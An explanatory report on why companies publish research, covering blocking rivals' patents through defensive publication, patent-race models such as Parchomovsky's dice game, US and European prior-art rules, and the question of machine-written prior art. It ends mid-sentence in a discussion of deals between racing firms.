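# Strategic publication of company research: blocking patents, steering rivals, setting standards, and the case of AI safety research

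## Why is it puzzling that companies publish their research?

Corporate publishing means releasing a company's research results in scientific journals, at conferences or in other places where anyone can read them. It is common across industries. *Do Firms Publish?* (Camerani, Rotolo and Grassano, 2018) examined 2,500 of the world's biggest corporate spenders on research and development (R&D) and found that 84% had contributed to at least one scientific publication between 2011 and 2015. Academic researchers co-wrote 58% of the papers. About 12% of the companies' articles were among the most-cited tenth of all articles, slightly more than the 10% expected by chance.

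Strategic disclosure means publishing research to change what rivals or other researchers do. A company may publish to stop others from patenting an invention, to draw outside researchers towards a problem, or to get its own technology adopted as the standard. AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI may have the same reasons for publishing research on the safety of the systems they sell.

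### What a company gives up

When a company publishes a paper, readers benefit from its research without paying for it. Economists call such a benefit a spillover. *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (Aghion and Jaravel, 2015) describes the traditional view that spillovers weaken a firm's reason to do research at all, because the firm bears the whole cost and captures only part of the return.

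Companies usually protect a discovery by keeping it secret or patenting it. A patent makes the discovery public, as the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) points out, but it gives the inventor an exclusive legal right in exchange. A journal article ends the secrecy without giving any such right. It can also prevent a later patent, because the patent office may count the company's own article as prior art, the already public material against which it judges an application.

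Spillovers hurt a company mainly when they reach its rivals. A drug company loses little if a university chemist learns from its paper, but it may lose sales if a competing drug company does. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) examine this difference in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*. In the model in their 2020 draft, a firm's research lowers its own cost of developing products and, because findings leak, its rival's cost too. The firm does best by adding research until the saving from one more unit equals the price of that unit plus the profit lost to the better-informed rival.

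A leak can turn a profitable research project into a loss. Suppose a project costs $10 million and saves the firm $15 million in development, for a gain of $5 million. If a leak lets a rival take $8 million of the firm's profit, the firm loses $3 million instead.

The study's data fit the model. Across 800,000 publications by American public companies between 1980 and 2015, firms published more when their own patents cited their science and less when rivals' patents cited it. Arora and colleagues do not claim that these relationships are causal. They also measure research by counting publications, so a company that kept doing research but stopped publishing it would look the same in their data as one that closed its laboratory.

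A company that publishes its research presents two puzzles. The first is why it pays for research that others can use, and the second is why it doesn't then keep the results secret.

### The standard answer: access to outside science

The economist Nathan Rosenberg took up the first puzzle in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (1990). His best-known answer is that basic research is a ticket of admission. A company with its own active scientists can take part in the wider research community and draw on what universities discover, even if its own findings never earn anything.

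Economists had treated R&D as a way to produce new information. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that firms also invest in it to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Their *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. A company may therefore pay for basic research even if most of the results become available to others, because the work gives it the background to exploit new science quickly, or to follow fast when a competitor makes a major advance.

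If only firms that do their own research can use what leaks from others, more leakage can give firms a reason to do more research, which is the opposite of the traditional view of spillovers. Cohen and Levinthal found that R&D intensity rose with spillovers in chemicals and electrical equipment, although the result fell just short of conventional statistical significance with one of their methods.

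None of this requires a company to publish anything. It could hire good chemists, have them read every journal, and keep their results secret. In *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management of the Public/Private Character of Knowledge*, Hicks (1995) explained why companies publish anyway. Research organisations barter knowledge, and much of it is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. A paper is evidence that its authors have such knowledge and are worth trading with. Camerani and colleagues note that academics share unpublished work more readily with people they expect to reciprocate, and may exclude those who never disclose anything. Publishing also gives away less than it seems to, because rivals often need tacit knowledge to reproduce a result and the company chooses what goes into the paper.

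Even specialists confuse the question of why companies do basic research with the question of why they publish it. Camerani and colleagues credited Rosenberg with the idea that publishing is the ticket. But in *Why do firms publish?* (2022), Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues described the ticket as doing basic research, and they left Rosenberg's article out of their sample because it does not explicitly consider publishing.

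The history of corporate research also fits poorly with the standard answer. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, show that corporate research in the United States emerged while American universities were still behind the scientific frontier. If companies built laboratories to absorb university science, they began when there was least of it nearby, though they could have been absorbing European science. More recently, according to Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*, research fell from 28% of American corporate R&D in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015, with development making up the rest, while university research and university start-ups grew. They suggest that large companies can now get outside science in a form that is easier to absorb. Doing research may still be a worthwhile way to gain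 access to outside science, but some companies seem to need less of it than they did.

### Three strategic explanations

In the standard account, a company accepts spillovers from publishing because of the benefits it gets in return. Strategic explanations begin with how a publication affects others.

The first is blocking. In 1994 the drug company Merck put data on human gene sequences into the public domain, which prevented others from patenting genes that Merck needed for its work on cardiovascular disease and cholesterol. The second is steering, in which a company that lacks the money or skill to pursue a problem publishes its early results, and university scientists take up the follow-on work, known as collateral research. The third is standard-setting, in which a company publishes the details of its technology so that other firms make compatible products, and each additional user makes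 the technology more valuable to the rest.

Rotolo and colleagues describe all three explanations and the Merck case. Blocking a patent can succeed even if only a patent examiner reads the document, but steering rivals and setting standards fail unless many people read the work and build on it. A large spillover is therefore a success for a company with either of those two aims.

### What scholars have counted

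Rotolo and colleagues wrote the fullest review of researchers' explanations for why firms publish. They searched a database and found 7,805 articles, of which 118 met their criteria, and the reference lists of those 118 led them to 46 more. They read all 164 studies sentence by sentence for statements about why firms publish, and sorted these into five incentives and 17 mechanisms.

| Incentive | Share of the 164 studies | Mechanisms |
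|---|---|---|
| Access to outside knowledge and resources | 35.4% | Showing commitment to open science; stimulating collateral research; encouraging competitors and suppliers to share |
| Attracting and retaining researchers | 33.5% | Showing what researchers can do; building their contacts; paying lower wages; monitoring performance |
| Reputation | 26.8% | Signalling discoveries and skills; gaining credibility with funders; spreading standards |
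| Patent strategy | 20.7% | Prolonging a patent race; lowering the expected value of a patent; broadening the firm's own patents; keeping inventions free to use |
| Commercialisation | 17.1% | Signalling new products and their quality; supporting claims about them; helping to win regulatory approval |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a study can discuss several incentives, and 42.1% of the studies name none.

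The table's percentages show how often scholars discuss each motive, so they don't rank the motives by their importance to companies. A study that repeats an earlier remark in passing counts as much as one that gathers evidence. The sample also leans towards particular industries, as 49 of the 72 firm-level studies cover a single sector, typically a research-heavy one such as pharmaceuticals, biotechnology or chemicals. Of the five motives, patent strategy has the least empirical research behind it. About 44% of the studies that mention it are conceptual or build economic models, so its 20.7% partly reflects theorists' interest in the idea.

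The categories also don't match the three strategic explanations. Blocking falls under patent strategy, but steering is one of three mechanisms under access to outside knowledge, and standard-setting is one of three under reputation. The published shares therefore include no separate figure for steering or standard-setting, even as topics of discussion.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Companies that publish for different reasons should publish differently. The table below lists the behavior expected under each explanation. These expectations are inferences from the mechanisms above and will hold only roughly in practice.

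| Explanation | Where the firm publishes | When | In what outlet | What it releases and withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to outside science | In fields where it needs university knowledge | Steadily, as research proceeds | Journals and conferences that academics respect, often with academic co-authors | Releases enough to earn standing as a scientific partner; withholds commercially sensitive detail |
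| Blocking | Close to inventions that rivals might patent, or around its own patents | Before a rival files | Any dated public source that a patent examiner can find | Releases enough technical detail to count against an application; withholds what it still hopes to patent |
| Steering | On problems it cannot or will not solve alone | Early, while outsiders are still choosing topics | Wherever the researchers it wants to attract will look | Releases problems, data and tools that make follow-on work easy; withholds what it needs to profit from the answers |
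| Standard-setting | Where products must work together | Before a competing design takes hold | Wherever potential adopters will look, with usable specifications | Releases everything an adopter needs; withholds the parts that it sells |

Outlet is probably the weakest of these clues, because a journal article is compatible with every row of the table. Even a company that wants only to block patents, and so gains nothing from prestige, has reason to choose a journal. Rotolo and colleagues cite evidence that scientific publications challenge the novelty of patent applications more than bulletins, leaflets or conference talks do. When a company publishes and what it withholds should be more informative. A burst of disclosures just before a rival's expected filing looks like blocking, while publishing a complete specification and withholding only the paid product looks like standard-setting.

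Explanations for why companies publish are hard to test against each other. *Why do technology firms publish scientific papers?*, a study of 85 small and midsize American nanotechnology firms, compared reputation, absorptive capacity and strategic spillovers as reasons to publish. The results only partly fit the standard account. Firms were more likely to publish when their work was associated with public science, but having a university collaborator made no significant difference.

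Publishing may also not be entirely the company's decision. Many scientists want to publish, and an employer that forbids it may have to pay them higher wages. Rotolo and colleagues report a study of postdoctoral biologists looking for jobs, in which the more science-minded employers paid lower wages. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, treat disclosure as a source of tension between the firm and its scientists, because openness that suits the scientists can hurt the firm's competitive position. A paper that looks like a move against a rival may therefore have started because a valued employee wanted to publish.

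One paper can also serve several purposes, such as broadening the reach of a patent and showing investors that the company's technology is good. Rotolo and colleagues stress that the five incentives are not mutually exclusive and that little evidence exists on how they combine. The effect of a publication is therefore weak evidence of the motive behind it. If university laboratories take up a problem after a company publishes on it, the company may have planned this, or its scientists may just have wanted the credit.

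The best evidence comes from cases where one incentive changes suddenly while the others stay the same. IESE Insight, a business school's research publication, describes a case in which some companies lost stock analysts who had been following them because brokerage houses merged or closed. Those companies responded by publishing more scientific papers, but they did not significantly increase their earnings forecasts or patent filings. The mergers and closures had not changed the companies' need for university science or their position in a patent race, so the extra papers were most likely meant for investors.

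## How can a publication stop a rival from getting a patent?

A defensive publication is a disclosure meant to stop others from patenting what it describes or anything close to it. It works because anyone can add to the prior art by publishing. The publisher doesn't need a patent, and often doesn't need a finished invention either.

### Novelty and nonobviousness

A patentable invention must be new. An American examiner rejects a claim for lack of novelty if a single earlier disclosure contains every element of the claim. An article about a bicycle lamp with a light sensor would not defeat a claim to a lamp with both a sensor and a solar panel, because the article doesn't disclose the panel.

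The novelty rule is of limited use to a company that wants to block a rival. Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000) point out in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* that a firm that could describe the rival's whole invention would usually apply for the patent itself. It might publish instead if it doubted that the invention was worth the cost of applying, or expected the patent office to refuse.

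A publication can block a patent even on something it does not fully describe, because an invention must be nonobvious, a requirement European law calls inventive step. The invention must be more than an obvious step beyond the prior art for a person of ordinary skill in the field. *Publish or Perish* (Parchomovsky, 2000) gives the example of two firms competing to develop a computer chip. Firm A has a design 10% faster than the best chip available, which would normally earn a patent. Firm B's design is only 5% faster, too small an advance to patent. If B publishes, A's chip is less than 5% faster than the best published design, and A may not get a patent either.

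The percentages simplify the legal test. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), examiners ask what a person of ordinary skill would have known at the time and what that person could reasonably have expected to do with the knowledge. If B's chip is faster because of better cooling and A's because of a new circuit layout, B's paper may not weaken A's patent application.

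B can also publish earlier than A can patent. According to Parchomovsky, a firm needs a working model of the invention to get a patent, but may need only theoretical results to stop a rival from getting one.

### How much a disclosure must teach

To defeat a patent claim on the ground that the invention isn't new, a publication must be enabling, meaning that a skilled person could use it to make the invention without undue experimentation. American examiners presume that a publication meets this standard, and the applicant has to prove that it doesn't.

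A recent dispute over gene editing shows how much this presumption can matter. Agilent Technologies held two patents on chemically modified guide RNA, the molecule that directs the CRISPR gene-editing system to its target. Its competitor Synthego challenged the patents using an abandoned patent application known as Pioneer Hi-Bred. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, Agilent argued that the application covered more than a quadrillion quadrillion possible combinations. The application listed four sequences that matched Agilent's claims but contained no test data showing that any of them worked.

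In June 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, upheld the cancellation of Agilent's patents. According to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB Decision Invalidating Agilent’s CRISPR Patents* (2025), a disclosure used to challenge a patent's novelty need only make one version of the invention workable without undue experimentation. Synthego (2026) announced in April that the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case. A document can therefore defeat a patent without reporting a successful experiment, even years after the patent was granted.

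The American standard is even looser for nonobviousness. The USPTO notes that even a description of a device that does not work is prior art for whatever it teaches. According to a March 2026 study for the Japan Patent Office, *AI発明の保護に関して* ("On the Protection of AI Inventions"), the European Patent Office's guidelines require that a skilled person be able to reproduce what a document discloses, whether the examiner cites it against novelty or inventive step. A sketchy disclosure is therefore more useful for blocking a patent in the United States than in Europe.

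The disclosure must also be public. In the United States, a printed publication counts if interested people with ordinary skill in the field could find it with reasonable diligence, even if nobody has read it. Lichtman and colleagues mention that even an unpublished doctoral dissertation can qualify if the public has access to it, but a confidential company report can't.

### Why the date matters

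Until 2013 the United States gave priority to the first inventor. A company that could show, with laboratory notebooks or other records, that it had conceived an invention before a rival published could "swear back" to the earlier date, and the publication then did not count against its patent application. For applications filed on or after 16 March 2013, the America Invents Act of 2011 gives priority to the first inventor to file, and a rival's publication can count if it appears at any time before the filing date.

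Suppose a company conceives an invention on 1 January, records it in a notebook and files for a patent on 10 May (the dates come from an example in Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2024), *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*). The company has published nothing, but a rival working independently publishes something close to the invention.

| When the rival publishes | Old rule: first to invent | New rule: first inventor to file |
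|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January | Counts against the company | Counts against the company |
| 1 January to 9 May | Does not count, if the company can prove its earlier date | Counts against the company |
| 10 May or later | Does not count | Does not count |

The new rule gives the rival 129 more days if the company's filing date stays the same. The gain will probably be smaller, because the rule also gives the company a reason to file sooner. If the company files on 1 February, the rival gains only 31 days.

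Under an exception to the old rule, a publication more than a year before the filing date blocked even the first inventor from getting a patent. If the company had waited until June of the following year to file, a paper published in March of the first year would have blocked its patent.

Lichtman and colleagues thought this exception was too narrow to help a laggard much. A laggard is a firm that is behind in a patent race, where several firms pursue the same invention and only the winner gets the patent. In their view, the American preference for first inventors protected the leader from a laggard's disclosures in much the same way that it protected the leader's claim to the patent. Parchomovsky had already noted in a footnote that a switch to first-to-file would give firms more time to block a rival's patent. The law has since moved toward first-to-file, and Valentine and colleagues find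 that firms then published more in fields where they lagged.

### When inventors publish before they file

American law gives inventors a one-year grace period to file for a patent after publishing an invention. If the inventor files within that year, the publication does not count against their application, but it does count against everyone else's.

An article on the legal site Mondaq works through a case set in 2013. A company discovers a cancer vaccine on 1 April. A university scientist independently makes the same discovery on 10 April and publishes it on 15 April. The company files for a patent on 1 May and the university on 1 June. Under the old American rule, the company would win because it invented first. Under the new rule, the university wins even though it invented and filed second. Its paper blocks the company's application but, because of the grace period, does not block the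 university's own.

The university's paper also protects it from later publications by others, but only where they disclose the same thing. Barley Snyder's *Shifting Strategies* (2013), a law firm's guide to the new rules, says that anything in a later disclosure that differs from the inventor's own becomes prior art against the inventor. If a competitor reads the university's paper and publishes several variations on the vaccine before 1 June, the university can still patent what it described but may lose the variations. The guide therefore advises inventors to disclose as fully as possible, but notes that a full disclosure may teach competitors too much.

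Europe has no general grace period. The European Patent Office disregards an earlier disclosure only if it took place less than six months before filing and either breached the inventor's confidence or was made by the inventor at an officially recognised international exhibition. In the vaccine case, the university's paper would probably leave both parties without a European patent. A company that wants to publish and keep its European rights should file first.

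### Where companies publish, and how it goes wrong

The law doesn't require publication in any particular outlet. Scientific journals are easy to search and clearly dated, but peer review takes time. Valentine and colleagues cite a survey in which about two thirds of science manuscripts completed review within three months, and roughly nine in ten within six. In the January-to-May example, a paper the rival submitted on 1 January would probably appear in time if review took three months, but too late if it took six. A preprint, which authors post online before peer review, avoids most of the delay.

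Some outlets exist mainly for defensive publication. The journal Research Disclosure prints short technical descriptions for a fee, and IP.com runs a searchable database of dated disclosures. Both let companies publish anonymously, so rivals can't tell whose research they are reading. Some companies have also run their own bulletins, and IBM's is the best known.

Even selling a product can disclose it. According to the patent firm Mathys & Squire (2026), the European Patent Office's 2026 guidelines treat a product on the market as prior art, along with every part of it that others can analyse.

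A defensive publication can fail in several ways:

- **It is vague.** An article that announces a faster chip without explaining the design teaches a skilled engineer almost nothing. An article that describes one design in detail may still leave rivals free to patent a different one.
- **It is hard to find.** A file on an unindexed company web page may not count as publicly accessible. Even if it does, an examiner with limited time may miss it and grant the patent. The publisher would then have to challenge the patent, which costs far more than a journal article.
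- **It is late.** A description that appears the day after the rival files is useless against that application, however complete it is.

A company that publishes only to block patents would prefer that its rivals learn nothing, but a publication counts against a rival's patent only for what it teaches, and only if it appeared where rivals could find it.

### The Merck Gene Index

The best-known defensive publication is a database. In the early 1990s, companies such as Human Genome Sciences and Incyte were building private collections of human gene sequences and applying for patents on them. American law allowed patents on isolated human genes until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2013. Merck, a drug company, did not want to pay for access to the genes it studied, but it risked needing licences from several of these firms.

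In 1994 Merck agreed to pay for a large effort at Washington University in St. Louis to sequence short fragments of human genes, known as expressed sequence tags. The scientists released the sequences through a public database, where even Merck's competitors could use them. The project became known as the Merck Gene Index.

The Index was well suited to blocking patents. Its sequences were exact, geneticists already searched the database that held them, and every entry had a date. Merck did not have to know which genes would matter, because the scientists released fragments in bulk.

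The Index's legal effect was probably strongest against patents on the fragments themselves. A fragment helps a scientist find the complete gene, but a firm that isolated the gene and worked out its function could argue that it had gone well beyond the database. Under the old American rule, a firm that had found a sequence before its release could also rely on that earlier date, which weakened the Index further and gave Merck reason to hurry. Rotolo and colleagues credit the release with keeping genes free for Merck's research, but some patents on those genes might have failed even without the release.

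Merck may have wanted to steer research as well as block patents, because university scientists who used the free data could make discoveries that Merck would later build on.

### Text written by machines

The Merck project took a large team of scientists. A language model can now produce thousands of technical descriptions at little cost, and a company could publish them all to try to block patents across a whole field.

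In its 2024 request for comments, the USPTO asked whether text that no human had reviewed should count as prior art, and whether it deserved the usual presumption that a disclosure is enabling. It also asked whether the volume of such text could make prior art less accessible, since a skilled person might be unable to find the relevant document. If so, a company that published millions of descriptions could undermine its own effort to block patents.

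Some large patent holders want tighter rules. Agilent's petition quotes the drug company Novartis, which told the USPTO that speculative or inoperable machine-made lists of theoretical compounds should not defeat patents. IBM went further and opposed the presumption for both human and machine authors.

Agilent Technologies raised the same worry at the Supreme Court. It imagined someone using AI to list every compound that chemists could make and that researchers had ever considered, then publishing the list as "cancer-curing chemical compounds". A drug company that later proved that one of them worked might then be unable to patent it. Synthego replied that Agilent was bringing up AI to make the case sound more pressing than it was, as Kass (2026) reported in *Synthego Urges Justices To Reject AI Bait In CRISPR Case*. The Pioneer Hi-Bred application did not involve AI, which supports Synthego's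 reply. But the ruling that the Supreme Court left in place makes Agilent's scenario more plausible, because it lets untested proposals count against a later patent.

Patent offices have so far said more about AI as an inventor than about AI as a source of prior art. USPTO guidance from November 2025, listed among its *Artificial intelligence resources*, applies the same inventorship test whether or not the inventor used AI. The Japan Patent Office study found no statute, examination guideline or court ruling on AI output as prior art in Japan, the United States, Europe, Germany, China or South Korea.

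Appeal boards at the European Patent Office have considered a related question, whether a chatbot's answer shows what a skilled person would have understood. In two cases, T 1193/23 and T 206/22, they decided that it did not. *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, by the patent attorneys Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues, discusses both decisions. One view it sets out is that a model's output counts only if someone made it public before the relevant date. An answer that a model could have given but nobody published would then not count against an applicant, but answers that a company had published in bulk still could.

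The Japanese study also interviewed 11 companies and research institutes and five legal experts. None wanted to exclude a document merely because a machine had written it. Several companies feared that mass publication would make patents harder to get and prior art more expensive to search, but most thought that the existing enablement rule would be enough if examiners applied it properly.

That confidence may not carry over to the United States. Under Japan's guidelines, an examiner cannot rely on a published invention if it is unclear whether a skilled person could make it, so doubt favours the applicant. In the United States, the presumption is that a skilled person could make it, and an applicant facing hundreds of machine-written disclosures might have to rebut that presumption for each one.

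## When does a firm that is behind in a patent race gain by publishing?

A firm that loses a patent race may be unable to sell the product it was developing. Amgen and Genetics Institute each patented a way of producing erythropoietin (EPO), a protein used as a drug. In 1991 an appeal court upheld only Amgen's patent, which, as Parchomovsky notes, effectively gave Amgen the American market. According to IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), losers are almost three times as likely as winners to abandon their invention, and those that continue have to find a technical way around the winner's patent.

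In the standard theory of patent races, a follower should drop out if the leader can be sure of keeping its lead (Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, 1983). People seem to behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. Kassab and Xie paired players in simulated races and found that those who were behind put in the least effort and those who were level put in the most (*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, 2025).

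Parchomovsky argued that a firm that expects to lose the race can also publish its unfinished results, so that neither firm gets the patent and both can sell the product.

### A patent race played with dice

Parchomovsky's model is a game between two new drug companies. Each pays $1 in research spending to roll a die with a 1 on three faces and a 4 on the other three. The number rolled is how many increments the firm has advanced beyond the prior art. Each firm sees the other's result and decides whether to pay another $1 for a second roll. After that it can file for a patent, publish or keep its results secret.

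A patent requires at least six increments beyond the prior art, so a firm needs to roll two 4s. The patent holder earns $20 and its rival earns nothing. If a publication blocks the patent, both firms sell the drug and earn $8 each. If both firms roll two 4s, each has an even chance of getting the patent, so each earns $10 on average.

Suppose first that publishing is impossible. A firm that starts with a 1 can't reach six, so it quits. Each firm has a one-in-four chance of rolling two 4s, and at least one of them does so in 7 cases out of 16, or 43.75%. Each firm always pays for the first roll and pays for the second half the time, so it spends $1.50 on average. It wins alone in 3 cases out of 16 and ties in 1, which makes its average payoff:

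(3/16 × $20) + (1/16 × $10) − $1.50 = $2.875

Now suppose that firms can publish. A firm that has rolled a 1 and a 4 has five increments, too few for a patent. But if it publishes them, a rival with eight is only three increments beyond the prior art and can't get a patent either. A firm with two 1s can't block a patent by publishing, because a rival with eight would still be six increments beyond the prior art. One firm has eight and the other five in 4 cases out of 16, so publication blocks a patent 25% of the time and lowers the chance of a patent to 18.75%.

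Publication also gives a trailing firm a reason to keep spending. If it rolls a 1 and its rival rolls a 4, a second roll will pay off when both firms roll a 4. That is a one-in-four chance of earning $8, worth $2 on average, for a cost of $1. Each firm now spends $1.75 on average, and its payoff is:

(4/16 × $8) + (1/16 × $20) + (1/16 × $10) − $1.75 = $2.125

Together, the two firms spend $3.50 on research instead of $3.00 and end up $1.50 worse off. The extra research accounts for 50 cents of that loss. The other dollar is lost because, in a quarter of races, two competitors earning $16 between them replace a monopolist earning $20.

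The option to publish hurts both firms when they are equal, but it may not when one is stronger. In a second version of the game, the stronger firm's die has a 4 on four of its six faces, and everything else stays the same.

| | Equal firms, no publishing | Equal firms, publishing allowed | Unequal firms, no publishing | Unequal firms, publishing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a patent | 43.75% | 18.75% | 58.33% | 25.00% |
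| Chance of a blocking publication | 0% | 25.00% | 0% | 33.33% |
| Chance of neither | 56.25% | 56.25% | 41.67% | 41.67% |
| Total R&D spending | $3.00 | $3.50 | $3.17 | $3.67 |
| Weaker firm's average payoff | $2.875 | $2.125 | $2.39 | $2.50 |
| Stronger firm's average payoff | $2.875 | $2.125 | $6.11 | $4.17 |

The option to publish raises the weaker firm's payoff by about 5% and cuts the stronger firm's by about 32%. The weaker firm makes two thirds of the publications because it more often needs to block its rival's patent.

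In Parchomovsky's article, the table for unequal firms mislabels the 33.33% chance of publication as the chance that neither firm obtains a patent, and rounding shifts some payoffs by a cent. Parchomovsky also writes that inequality slightly raises the ratio of publications to patents, but his figures give four publications for every three patents in both versions.

The weaker firm's gain also depends on how much profit remains after a publication. Parchomovsky acknowledges that real firms may earn much less than $8, because anyone can use what the publication discloses, including companies that were never in the race. If each firm earned less than about $7.67, even the weaker firm would be better off if nobody could publish. It would still publish once it had fallen behind, because it would earn a small profit by publishing and nothing by losing the race.

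Real firms also can't see each other's progress. A firm may publish because it wrongly believes that it is losing, or that it is in a race at all. In Parchomovsky's example, two companies are working on treatments for the same disease, but the treatments turn out to be different drugs.

### Publishing to stay in the race

In the dice game, a firm publishes only after its last roll, so it gives up nothing by publishing. *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar 2006) models a race with several stages that continues after a firm publishes. In this model, firms publish when they are behind and their rival is close to winning. Publication sets both firms back, prolongs the race and gives the one behind a chance to catch up.

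An example, with numbers that are not Bar's, shows how a firm can gain by setting itself back. Suppose a patent requires five steps beyond the prior art. The leader has taken four steps, and the follower has taken the first two of those four. In each round, a coin toss decides which firm takes its next step. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs three, so the follower wins the patent only if it gets the next three tosses, a 12.5% chance.

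If the follower publishes its two steps, they become prior art. The leader is then two steps beyond the prior art and needs three more, while the follower needs five. The leader is still two steps ahead, but that lead is less secure in a longer race. The follower's chance of winning rises to 22.7%, and the average number of rounds remaining rises from 1.75 to 5.3.

The follower gains much less by publishing early. If the patent required ten steps instead of five, publishing the same two steps would raise the follower's chance of winning only from 29.1% to 31.5%. That small gain might not cover the cost of a longer race, which is a reason to wait until the rival is close to winning.

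In Bar's model, firms are also more likely to publish if they are patient and if their research has a high chance of success. This fits the coin-toss race, where publication postpones the prize, which matters less to a patient firm, and extra rounds help a follower only if it can make progress in them. Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti (2000), in *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race*, also find that disclosure lengthens the race, giving a trailing firm a better chance to catch up.

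Bar also finds that firms have further reasons to publish when they are unequal, including protecting profits from an earlier patent. A company whose current drug is selling well may publish to delay a rival's better drug, even if it has little interest in making the new drug itself.

### What a laggard risks by publishing

Eisenberg (2000) replied to Parchomovsky's article in *The Promise and Perils of Strategic Publication to Create Prior Art*. In a longer critique of the article, Lichtman and colleagues accept that a firm that is behind can in theory gain by publishing, but doubt that it will often want to, because it might destroy a patent it could have won.

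Lichtman and colleagues express this as a condition. Let x be the value of the patent if nobody publishes, and α the share of that value that survives a publication. Let p be the chance that the laggard wins from behind, and v the profit it expects from selling whatever nobody can now patent. Publishing pays if:

v > p(1 − α)x

The right-hand side is the patent value that publication destroys, multiplied by the laggard's chance of winning the patent. Suppose the patent is worth $100 million, publishing would destroy 40% of its value, and the laggard has a 20% chance of winning. Publishing then costs the laggard $8 million on average, so it should publish only if it expects to earn more than that in the open market. Lichtman and colleagues doubt that it usually will, because publication invites other companies into the same market. They suspect that a small chance of a large prize will often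 be worth more to the laggard than a modest but certain profit.

The dice game avoids this problem. A firm that publishes after two rolls has no chance of winning, so p is zero and any profit is enough to justify publishing. The critique is also harder to apply to Bar's race, but for a different reason: publishing can increase the laggard's chance of winning the remaining patent. In the coin-toss example, that chance rises from 12.5% to 22.7%. Leaving aside delay and extra research costs, the laggard gains even with no open-market profit if the patent keeps more than about 55% of its value.

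A publication may also help the leader. In the coin-toss example the leader learns nothing, because it has already taken both published steps. But a firm can be behind overall and still know something its rival doesn't. If one of the two published steps is new to the leader, the leader needs two more steps instead of three. The follower's chance of winning then falls to 10.9%, which is lower than if it had published nothing. A follower therefore does best to publish what the leader already knows, though it may have trouble finding out what that is.

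Publishing quietly reduces this danger. Lichtman and colleagues mention a court decision suggesting that a paper in a foreign language, held by a single foreign library, could count as prior art. They also describe the statutory invention registration, whose strategic use Eisenberg discusses. This was a document that an inventor could file with the patent office, and it counted as prior art from the day of filing even if the public saw it much later. The America Invents Act abolished the procedure, but an ordinary patent application, once the patent office publishes it, still counts as prior art against others from the day of filing.

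A disclosure can even help the leader in court. American judges treat the failure of other researchers as evidence that an invention was not obvious, and the Federal Circuit has called such evidence "virtually irrefutable". A paper that shows a competent rival working on the same problem without solving it may support the leader's patent. If the rival gives up and copies the invention, judges may also count the copying as evidence that the invention was not obvious.

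Parchomovsky expected hindsight bias to help the laggard. Once people know that an invention succeeded, they tend to think it was predictable, which makes an earlier publication look closer to the invention than it was. He notes that the Federal Circuit invalidated about 30% of the patents litigated before it between 1982 and 1994 for obviousness or lack of novelty. That figure doesn't show how much hindsight affected the judges, because many of those patents may really have been obvious or not new.

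### The objections under current law

Lichtman and colleagues argued that laggards had almost no good time to publish under the old first-to-invent rule. Before the leader had a complete idea of the invention, a publication could count against the leader, but the laggard might still overtake it and win. Once the leader had a complete idea and could prove the date, the laggard could no longer win and had little to lose by publishing, but the leader then had a full year from the publication to file for its patent.

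Parchomovsky thought the first inventor's advantage mattered little in practice, because only 0.1% of applications led to an interference, the formal procedure for deciding who had invented first. But applicants could also swear to an earlier invention date without an interference, so the rarity of interferences is weak evidence about how well the law protected leaders.

The dice game fits the old law poorly. In the game, the losing firm publishes after seeing that its rival has eight increments. By that point, a real leader would usually have had a complete idea of the invention and a year to file. The game fits current American law better, because a publication can now count against the leader until the day it files.

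Current law may also reduce how much a laggard needs to disclose. Thomas (2025), in *The Scope of the Prior Art*, observes that the America Invents Act expanded what counts as prior art. A publication can make an invention obvious in combination with other documents if a skilled person had some reason to combine them. When an examiner has more documents to draw on, the laggard's own publication has to add less.

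The leader can respond by filing sooner. If it files on the day its invention is ready, the laggard can block it only by publishing before then, while the leader still has work to do. At that point the laggard may still hope to win, and the new law gives it more reason to hope because it can now win by filing first. The change in the law has removed most of the legal objection to Parchomovsky's strategy, but it has strengthened the objection that the laggard might still win the race.

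### Would the firms make a deal instead?

A laggard with something to publish could ask the leader to pay for its silence. In the dice game, a patent is worth $20 to the leader, while publication leaves each firm with $8. The laggard should accept anything above $8, and the leader should be willing to pay up to $12. If they split the difference, the leader gets its patent and pays the laggard $10.

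If the unequal firms always made this deal, the weaker one could expect $3.17, up from $2.39 in a race without publication, and the stronger one about $4.83. Parchomovsky says in a footnote that both would earn less than in a race without publication, but this is true only of the stronger firm. The weaker firm would also still pay for a second roll when it fell behind, because the roll might give it something to threaten the leader with.

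Parchomovsky doubted that firms would often reach such deals, partly because of a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow had identified in selling unpatented information. A buyer can't judge what the information is worth without seeing it, and once the buyer has seen it, the seller has nothing left to sell. Parchomovsky also expected that a leader that paid one laggard would soon face threats from others and struggle to tell which were bluffs.

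Lichtman and colleagues reply that Arrow's problem does not arise here, because the laggard is willing to give its information away. It can show the leader a finished article during talks, then publish it as planned if the talks fail or shred it if they succeed.

This reply is weaker when the leader's invention is ready, because the leader can file for its patent the same day it reads the article, which makes the laggard's threat worthless. Lichtman and colleagues recognise that delay favours the leader for this reason. Their reply is more convincing when the leader is still months away from filing, although even then the article may teach it something useful.

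They see several other obstacles to a deal:

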